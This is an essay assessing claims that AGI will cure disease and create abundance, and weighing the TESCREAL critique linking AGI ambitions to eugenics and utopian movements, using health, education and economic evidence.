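At the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son said that superintelligence would solve "the issues that mankind would never, ever have thought that we could solve", according to the transcript of Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Sam Altman was more specific. When the president asked about medicine, Altman predicted that people would see "diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate".

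Morozov quotes Altman as writing in 2022 that AGI was probably necessary for humanity to survive, because "our problems seem too big" to solve without better tools, and in 2023 that it could "elevate humanity by increasing abundance". In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman called intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress". He wrote that "we can theoretically have anything else" with plenty of both "(and good governance)".

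Altman mentions good governance only in brackets, but it matters more than that suggests. A country with good governance has already solved much of what critics mean by a political problem. If governance limits progress, as intelligence and energy do, Altman needs to explain how AGI would improve it or why the other two limits matter more.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more careful case. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it still could not speed up.

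He borrows his method from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps with a task only if a lack of intelligence is what holds the task back. Amodei lists five other things that might:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
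- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as Amodei thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
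- **Physical laws.** Nobody can travel faster than light.

Because of these limits, Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". But he expects intelligence to find ways around most of the limits eventually. For example, an AI could help build a larger accelerator faster, or design cell experiments that replace slower ones on animals.

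Amodei expects the most from AI in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He gives several reasons to think that these discoveries depend more on insight than on equipment. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill. Many come from small projects that nobody thought promising. Some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If he is right, powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and thinks it could include the end of most cancers, the prevention of Alzheimer's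 disease and a doubling of the human lifespan.

Amodei's estimate depends on how many discoveries can proceed at once. Suppose ten discoveries each need three years of experiments. Ten teams can finish them all in three years if they are independent, but if each depends on the one before, they will take thirty years however many teams there are. Amodei believes that many of the important discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but that enough depend on others for him to doubt that AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

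He also answers the objection that new drugs would still have to go through slow clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Standard statistical calculations support this. Researchers need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in survival from 50% to 52%, but only about 20 to detect a rise from 50% to 90%. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a trial of 40 people would probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, and a one-year trial can't show what a drug does after ten years. A highly effective treatment would therefore shorten testing for benefit more than testing for harm.

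Amodei is less confident outside medicine. He doubts that AI can reduce poverty as reliably as it can invent things, because economies involve many human constraints, including corruption. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict. He therefore grants much of what Morozov says about politics, while still making a very large promise about disease.

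### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Amodei that the world outside the computer sets the pace of change, but they expect much slower change than he does. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides technological progress into stages. *Invention* produces a new method, *innovation* turns the method into products, *adoption* is the decision of a person or company to use one, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a society. The law review site Jotwell illustrates the sequence with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms taking up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity.

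Electricity is also their best evidence. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity had still not appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to experiment to learn how to do this.

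Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to adopt new tools. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. More intelligent developers might have noticed the mistake sooner, but hospitals would still have needed to check the tool.

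In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a step that was not causing the delay. A machine that drafts a permit application instantly saves little time if officials take months to decide on it. Many earlier attempts to remove the remaining delay may also have failed. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

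Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how far AI can loosen the limits they all accept. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits will take decades to arrive, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system and no improvement in its design can remove them. Their argument holds for laws, which a legislature has to change, but less so for laboratory methods, which a better system might replace. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how large the change will be, and both sides could be right.

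Slow diffusion would only delay the promised benefits, but if Morozov's critique of solutionism is right, some will never come, because the promise rests on a wrong description of the problem. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) is closer to Morozov's view. It criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve "the dross and cruft of human institutions" and leave pure progress behind. That picture is wrong because, as the sepsis tool shows, some of the procedures that slow a technology down also protect the people it is meant to help.

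### What blocks a solution

Whether more intelligence would solve a problem depends on what is blocking the solution. If nobody knows what to do, intelligence can supply the missing knowledge. If people know what to do but can't find or afford enough skilled labour, a machine that works cheaply can replace that labour. Intelligence helps much less when people know what to do and could afford it, but somebody would lose by it or people want different outcomes.

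Most real problems combine all three obstacles. Hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver, is a good example because a cure already exists. The old treatment involved months of injections with harsh side effects and failed in about half of patients. Tablets introduced from 2013 cure more than 95%, usually within three months. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that of the roughly 50 million people infected in 2022, only 36% had been diagnosed and 20% treated.

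Those figures make it possible to compare improvements.

| Improvement | People cured per 100 infected |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| A drug that never fails | 20 |
| Treatment for everyone already diagnosed | 34 |
| Diagnosis for everyone, with the same share of them treated as now | 53 |
| Diagnosis and treatment for everyone | 95 |

A perfect drug would cure one more person in every hundred than the current tablets do. Better science was the most valuable contribution before 2013, but since the tablets were discovered, science has no longer been the main obstacle.

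Much of the remaining work is labour, because people can carry the virus for decades without symptoms and health workers have to find them, test them and make sure they come back for the tablets. AI could help now, without being superintelligent, by picking out likely carriers from medical records, arranging appointments and answering patients' questions in their own language.

The rest of the problem is who should pay. Gilead launched its drug in the United States at $84,000 a course, and many states' health programmes for the poor then restricted it to patients whose livers were already badly damaged. Manufacturers of generic copies have since sold a course for less than $100 in some countries. Patients and taxpayers want a low price, while investors want a reward for the risk they took and might not fund the next cure without it. A machine could estimate the effects of each price, but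 it could not make the parties agree on whose loss matters more.

Even so, intelligence can sometimes ease a conflict. In 2019 Louisiana agreed to pay a Gilead subsidiary a fixed sum for as many courses of its drug as the state needed for prisoners and people on its health programme for the poor. The company had a predictable income, and the state could treat an extra patient at no extra cost for the drug. An AI might think of other bargains of this kind. Amodei similarly suggests using AI to find common ground between citizens. This works only where both sides would prefer some other arrangement to the present one, and it is the same arrangement for both.

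Egypt, which once had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, made the largest effort to deliver the cure. An earlier public health campaign had helped to cause the epidemic by treating another disease with reused needles. Over seven months in 2018 and 2019, the government tested nearly 50 million people and offered free treatment with cheap drugs made in the country. Scientists had to develop the cure first, but the government also had to decide to pay for the tests and tablets.

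Amodei could reply that better science can make such campaigns unnecessary. He gives the example of malaria, where health workers must treat people every time they fall ill. A vaccine given once would be much easier to deliver, and altering mosquitoes so that they no longer carried the disease could take only a few central decisions. This is a strong reply because new knowledge can remove a shortage of labour, but it does not always do so. A hepatitis B vaccine has existed since the 1980s, yet fewer than half of the world's newborns receive the recommended dose at birth. Altering mosquitoes also creates a new conflict, because they fly into countries that may not have agreed to it.

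Amodei writes that medicines generally reach patients once companies have developed them, but also that many existing health measures have not reached everyone. Both claims can be true because the first fits rich countries better than poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years if governments and charities make a huge effort.

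### Evidence from health, education and growth

The best evidence that AI can relieve a shortage of skilled labour comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the work of reading the scans, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

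Finding more cancers is valuable only if it leads to better outcomes, and the evidence for that is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. The trial also illustrates Amodei's point about the speed of the physical world. It began in 2021, and the researchers had to wait about two years after each woman's screening to learn which cancers had been missed. More intelligence could not have shortened that wait, though an AI might one day find an earlier sign that predicts the same result.

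Sweden already invited women to regular screening and had hospitals ready to treat those who needed it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about women in countries with no screening programme. AI could make a programme affordable there if radiologists are the scarce resource, but it will not lead to one if the government prefers to spend the money on something else.

Cheap AI tutoring may leave out what helps students most, even if it could ease another shortage of labour by reaching the many families who cannot afford a private tutor. In his 2013 book Morozov cited research at Williams College, in the United States, which found that face-to-face contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their subject or grades did. The finding comes from a single college, and keen students may seek out their professors more.

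Learning also takes effort that only the student can make. A radiologist's finished reading is useful to the patient whoever did the work, but a student who gets the same kind of help may hand in a better essay and learn nothing. Morozov made a similar point about online courses in 2013, that technology can deliver what people measure instead of what they wanted. None of this shows that AI tutors fail, and researchers can run experiments to find out which uses of them help students learn.

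People also disagree about what schools should aim for. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI use by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The two districts could learn from better studies how AI affects test scores, but parents and teachers would still have to decide how much those scores matter compared with concentration, friendship or the ability to write without help.

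Promises of abundance are harder to test because they concern the whole economy. One early sign is how much people use AI at work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Productivity, the amount that people produce in an hour of work, is a more direct test of whether AI is relieving costly labour. AI use at 2024 levels raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The models have improved greatly since then, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson still thought the economy looked much as it would with any other major technology. He found average GDP growth, low unemployment, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable.

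Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would double their output in less than four years. American figures from early 2026 do not suggest a change on that scale, but they cannot refute him, because he was describing the years after powerful AI arrives.

By May 2026 AI could do much more than in 2024, but economic growth had stayed ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts. Defenders of the promises can cite the same history of electricity, which also had no visible effect on economic statistics for decades before it transformed industry. The growth figures are evidence against the view that abundance would arrive as soon as the models were good enough, but they cannot show whether the benefits are delayed or will never come. They also would not capture some of the most important benefits, since a cure for a cancer of old age would save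 lives without raising output per hour much.

### Is AGI itself a solutionist goal?

Claims like Son's are open to the charge of solutionism because they imply that every unsolved problem persists for lack of intelligence. Hunger is a clear counterexample, since the world's farmers already grow enough food for everyone and people go hungry mainly because of war and poverty. Amodei hopes that AI will bring better crops, as plant breeders did in the Green Revolution of the twentieth century, which saved millions of lives. Better crops would help farmers with poor harvests but would do little for a town under siege.

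Amodei mostly escapes the charge, since he names human constraints as a limit and is less confident where they are strongest. But Morozov's deeper criticism, about who defines the problem, applies to parts of his essay. Amodei worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse technologies that would benefit them. He thinks coercing them would be wrong and hopes a better understanding of science will persuade them. "Problem" may be the right word when someone refuses an effective vaccine, but when someone declines a drug to improve their mood or concentration, it is Amodei who has decided that their refusal is a problem.

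The best general defence of the promises is that many conflicts come from scarcity. Amodei expects AI to make it much cheaper to cut carbon emissions, which would make many objections "moot". He has a good point, because people quarrel less bitterly over who should pay a bill when it is smaller, and cheap solar panels have already persuaded people whom no climate treaty would have moved. Some conflicts would remain, because a coal miner loses his job however cheap the alternative is. Other conflicts are over things that nobody can make abundant, such as political power or a particular piece of land.

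The charge of solutionism does not make it a mistake to build AGI. A laboratory could pursue it to speed up medical research and make skilled work cheaper, which are reasonable hopes on the evidence so far, without promising anything about war or inequality. But the charge does mean that supporters can claim cures and saved labour as likely results of a capable machine without also claiming that these benefits would be shared fairly. Their distribution would depend on what governments, companies and voters did with the machine.

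The goal becomes solutionist when people use it as a reason to put off political decisions. Morozov thinks this is already happening. He would prefer a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education, arguing that libraries and scholarships also make people more intelligent. This is a weak argument about money, because investors who gave up on data centres would be unlikely to build libraries instead, but it is a stronger argument about policy. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world was not going to meet its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back to save energy. If AI succeeded, engineers would have better ways to cut emissions, but governments would still have to make people use them and decide who should pay, after several more years of warming.

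## Do the ideas behind AGI descend from eugenics and utopian thought?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper in the journal First Monday (April 2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the grand hopes for AGI descend from eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock. Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute set up to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI. Torres spent years in one of the movements the paper attacks. Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many people in AI treat AGI as an obvious goal even though, in their view, nobody could test such a machine for safety.

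Their answer is a group of seven overlapping movements. Torres made the acronym from the initials.

| Movement | What its members believe | Prominent members |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit if people and markets are free. | Max More |
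| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in history, the Singularity. | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about. | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can. | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
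| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism grew out of eugenics, and that the other movements grew out of transhumanism or took shape among transhumanists. They say that several of the movements have people and funders in common, and that all seven share a vision of superior beings, human or digital, who spread among the stars. In their account, people with that vision founded or financed the companies building AGI, and the prejudices of the old eugenicists persist among them. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

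The argument makes three claims that each need their own evidence: a historical claim about where the ideas came from, a causal claim about what drives the race to AGI, and a moral claim about what is wrong with it.

### From Galton to the transhumanists

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that people inherit their abilities, and that careful marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, many early eugenicists thought they were building a utopia. Galton wrote a novel about a society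 where people had to pass mental tests before they could have children.

One link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 used "transhumanism" as a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics. At the event that Truthdig recorded, Torres said that eugenicists in the first wave tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children, while those in the second hope to change individuals directly, through genetic engineering and other technologies. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a later defence of the idea, Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because eugenicists wanted to perfect the species and transhumanists want to go beyond it.

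Huxley's role is weaker evidence than it first appears. He wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is very different from replacing people with digital minds. Max More and a colleague founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists, 31 years after Huxley's essay. They used the word "transhumanism", as he had, but that does not show that they took their ideas from his eugenics.

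Later transhumanists' proposals are better evidence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dismisses selective breeding as slow and morally and politically difficult, but discusses in detail how parents might select embryos for intelligence. Philosophers who defend such choices sometimes call them "liberal eugenics" because parents would decide without state coercion. Torres doubts that the practice would stay liberal. If most parents in a city chose embryos for high test scores, for example, the rest might feel they had to do the same for their children's sake. Even then, a clinic offering a choice would not commit the wrong of sterilising people against their will. The comparison is fair in that both the clinic and a forced sterilisation programme rank possible children by their expected abilities.

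### Intelligence as a ranking of people

Eugenics also influenced the idea of intelligence that AI researchers inherited. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling others. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the ability to deliberate. European colonisers said much the same of the peoples they conquered, and men said it of women. Cave believes this history helps explain the fear of superintelligence, because people who assume the cleverest should rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. That may be why the fear comes easily to some people, but a machine able to take control could do so whether or not anyone thought it had the right.

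The biologist Stephen Jay Gould told the history of intelligence testing in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised his test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he warned against treating the score as a measure of something fixed. But during the First World War, American psychologists tested about 1.75 million army recruits and took the results as evidence of inborn ability. Yet one question asked whether Crisco, a cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, and a recent immigrant who had never seen it advertised would have had to guess.

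Gould believed that the testers had made two mistakes: they treated intelligence as a single thing in the head because they had a single number for it, and they used the number to rank people by worth. His book also accused a nineteenth-century skull collector, Samuel Morton, of unconsciously skewing his measurements, but anthropologists who remeasured about half of the skulls in 2011 found that Morton had been mostly accurate. Psychologists also object that Gould was too quick to dismiss *g*, the common factor in mental test scores. Neither criticism justifies ranking people by worth, because a test can predict how well people will do at school without measuring how much their lives matter.

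In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI. The first version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in the Wall Street Journal signed by 52 academics. The statement defended research that had come under attack after *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about intelligence, class and race. It also asserted that average IQ differs between racial groups and that genetics might be part of the reason. Critics objected, and a later version of the paper dropped the citation.

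The definition itself did not mention race. It described intelligence as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, which most people would accept. But the episode does show that researchers at a leading company looked for a definition of intelligence and either did not know where this one came from or did not mind.

The ten-domain definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues is more closely linked to eugenics than anything Huxley wrote. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is partly named after Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who advocated eugenics for much of his life. In 1997 an American psychological foundation postponed a lifetime award to him after critics drew attention to his writings on eugenics.

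The historical claim is therefore partly right. Eugenicists helped shape both transhumanism and the measurement of intelligence, and people who talk about AGI draw on both. But Gebru and Torres leave out part of AGI's ancestry. The Dartmouth proposal came two years before Huxley's essay and 33 years before the Extropy Institute, and it owed more to mathematics and the new digital computers than to any plan for improving the human race.

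### One vision or seven?

Torres has used several tests for who belongs to the bundle. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres first applied the label to people who endorse most or all of the seven ideologies, then to anyone linked to more than one. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* makes membership depend on a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more new species to replace or transform humanity.

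These tests give different results. Someone who posts on LessWrong, the Rationalists' website, and buys malaria nets on the advice of effective altruists is linked to two of the movements, but may not want humanity to become something else. Torres now accepts that some effective altruists do not belong. This makes the charge fairer, but it also means critics cannot establish what someone believes from the conferences they attended.

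In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should settle other stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections, free speech and equal laws. Anyone explaining American politics to the peasant would have to describe those shared beliefs, but would not conclude from them that the two parties had the same programme.

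Torres replies that the differences are small compared with the similarities. Yudkowsky would build superintelligence once researchers knew how to give it human values, while Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, would build it as soon as possible. According to Torres, both look forward to posthuman minds that capture the energy of stars and fill the galaxies.

How much the resemblance matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Yudkowsky and Verdon may hope for similar things a million years from now, but they want opposite laws next year, and the label hides that difference from a legislator voting on a ban. Brennan's comparison doesn't rule out criticism of shared premises, since a monarchist could fairly object to the premises that Republicans and Democrats share. Gebru and Torres can likewise object to the premises that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, as long as they attribute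 to each man only the beliefs he holds.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise the label from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University, according to Bungacast, a podcast on which they discussed the label. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they argue that it groups together philosophies with incompatible politics, and that people who use it judge each philosophy by its worst adherents. Each of the seven has a progressive wing. The socialist biologists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were imagining redesigned humans in the 1920s, long before Silicon Valley. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the objections to the billionaires, but they fear that if the left condemns every ambitious idea about technology, it will leave the future to them. They want a left futurism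 that would, for example, make life-extending medicine available to everyone.

Some transhumanists are socialists, so transhumanism does not lead inevitably to the politics of Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who helped to finance DeepMind. But the people who financed AGI were seldom socialists, so this does not answer the criticism of them. Torres has since specified that the core of the bundle is a *libertarian* transhumanism. *Left Transhumanism*, an interview by Hughes, suggests that libertarians have real power among transhumanists, since a party activist reports in it that ordinary members are moving left while the leadership remains libertarian. Left-wing origins do not rule out a link to eugenics either, since many socialists of Haldane's generation supported it.

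Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the industry hold these beliefs. Sirius, a writer with long ties to transhumanism, asked Torres in an interview whether a lot of people accept the whole bundle. Torres claims elsewhere that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One LessWrong reader replied that 5% to 10% of adults there seemed more likely. Both are guesses. An anonymous survey of employees at the frontier labs could settle this, for example by including questions about whether they hope a new species will replace humanity and whether that hope influenced their choice of job.

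### What drives the race?

The ideas mattered when the companies began. In August 2010, Demis Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel had founded. He afterwards approached Thiel at Thiel's mansion and persuaded him to invest in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is active among the Rationalists, also invested early. By then, Thiel had given more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

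Later labs had similar backers. Musk and Thiel, both influenced by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, were among those who pledged money to OpenAI at its founding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within about a year. Globaia reports that $500 million of it came from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist in business. Although Yudkowsky wants AGI research to stop, Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

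Torres's *TESCREAL*, an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, makes a stronger causal claim than this evidence supports. It argues that the AGI race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission of realizing utopia", and that critics should study this root cause as well as harms such as the exploitation of workers. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* argues that no explanation of the race can be exhaustive without mentioning all seven ideologies. *TESCREAL* also adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the bundle's roots and dates the movement itself to the early 1990s.

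That may be true, but a full explanation would also have to include video games, which created the market for the chips later used to train neural networks. A factor can be part of the explanation without being a major cause. Judging how much the ideas mattered requires asking what would have happened without them.

Perhaps companies would have pursued general machines for profit. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want to make money and argues only that profit is not the whole explanation. Profit explained very little in 2010, because only someone who already believed in AGI was likely to fund DeepMind. It explained more by 2023. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, about 14 times what Anthropic had raised at its start, and Microsoft had customers for whatever OpenAI built.

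Another possible explanation for the pursuit of AGI is that human-level AI was the field's original aim in the 1950s, so researchers might have returned to it whenever their methods improved. Neural networks began to win image recognition competitions in 2012 for reasons that had little to do with transhumanism, and someone would probably have tried to make them more general. Gebru and Torres can reply that most of the field had abandoned the original aim, and that the people who revived it, including Shane Legg and Goertzel, who wanted a "transhuman AGI", moved in transhumanist circles. This is a good argument that transhumanists acted first, but it does not show that nobody else would have done the same a few years later.

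Two Chinese companies are pursuing AGI although neither grew out of the Extropians or effective altruism. Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune in computerised share trading, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and says that its aim is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's first goal. Both companies took up the goal after ChatGPT had shown what a general model could do, so they may have been following the American labs. They are evidence that the race can continue without these ideologies, but they do not show that it would have started without them.

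The causal claim holds up well for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is weaker for the current race, because Microsoft, Alibaba and the Chinese government would still have reasons to continue even if every transhumanist in California changed their mind.

### When do origins matter?

Tracing the ideas behind AGI to eugenics or utopian thought, however completely, would not show that AGI was a bad idea. Judging a belief true or false only by where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Galton invented the statistical measure of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another committed eugenicist, did more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening assigned women at random, and Fisher's opinions do not make its results less reliable. Likewise, Cattell's support for eugenics does not make the ten-domain test of AGI inaccurate.

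The same method can be applied to anyone's ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about earthly paradises to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. That ancestry doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong, just as the genealogy they trace doesn't make the transhumanists wrong. Brennan makes a related mistake when arguing that Torres's critique comes from a "complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for a halt to further technological innovation, and Brennan is right that this would be terrible for people who depend on ventilators or new medicines, but Torres could still be right about Huxley.

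Origins do matter when people have inherited an assumption without checking it. If psychologists first ranked people on a single scale because they wanted to decide who should have children, researchers who now rank minds on a single scale have a reason to check whether it suits their own purpose, though they may find that it does.

They also matter when somebody asks for trust. A legal argument is equally valid whoever makes it, but a defendant would be right to worry on learning that the judge belonged to a racist club. Similarly, when a company promises that its AGI will benefit everyone, the public cannot yet inspect the benefits and has to rely partly on what the company's leaders think of other people. The leaders' present attitudes are much better evidence of whether to trust that promise than the opinions of the biologist Julian Huxley, who died in 1975.

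### Do the old prejudices persist?

The most notorious evidence is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, which contained a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres found the email, and Bostrom published an apology in January 2023. He repudiated the whole email as disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. Torres objects that Bostrom never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Bostrom wrote that he would leave experts to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email.

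Gebru and Torres also point to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future, meaning that humanity might evolve to be less intelligent if less intellectually gifted people kept having more children than others. This was a standard worry of the first eugenicists. But Bostrom went on to play down the risk, in a part of the paper that Truthdig does not quote. He noted that IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century and that evolution was too slow to matter before technology made the question irrelevant.

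Other examples are harder to explain away. According to Globaia, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120. People who worked on AI scored highest, while people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. The work of the philosopher Peter Singer inspired effective altruism. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and Helga Kuhse argued that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many disabled people regard that as a judgement on the value of their own lives.

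It is hard to know how typical any of this is. Torres told the Truthdig audience that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in these movements, "they sort of pop up everywhere". Someone who searched thirty years of messages from any group of a similar size, such as surgeons or trade unionists, might find the same. A fair test would compare the movements with people of the same age, education and country. Effective altruists have also given large sums for malaria nets, most of which protect children in Africa, and a movement of convinced racists would be unlikely to choose that as one of its main charities.

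Gebru and Torres also link these attitudes to the treatment of people who build and use AI. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The work caused real harm, and some of the workers said it had left them mentally scarred. But the same contractor had employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi at similar wages. Companies often pay poor people little for unpleasant work because they can, which explains those wages without a theory about posthumans.

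On this evidence, several influential people have held views that resemble those of the eugenicists, and some institutions should be embarrassed by how they have ranked people. The evidence does not establish that such views are common in the movements or that they determine how the labs behave.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

The critics' other moral worry is that people who expect a vast and happy future will sacrifice people alive today to secure it. This worry does not depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from.

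Bostrom set out the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which Musk later called "likely the most important paper ever written". Bostrom assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Those figures give 10³⁸ minds living at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster prevents 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second. Readers who doubt that a simulation could be conscious can assume ten billion ordinary humans around each star instead, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

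Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who accepts these figures should care far more about making technology safe than about developing it quickly, even though the figures seem to justify reckless haste. Suppose that the future could last a billion years. A one-year delay would waste only a billionth of it, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.

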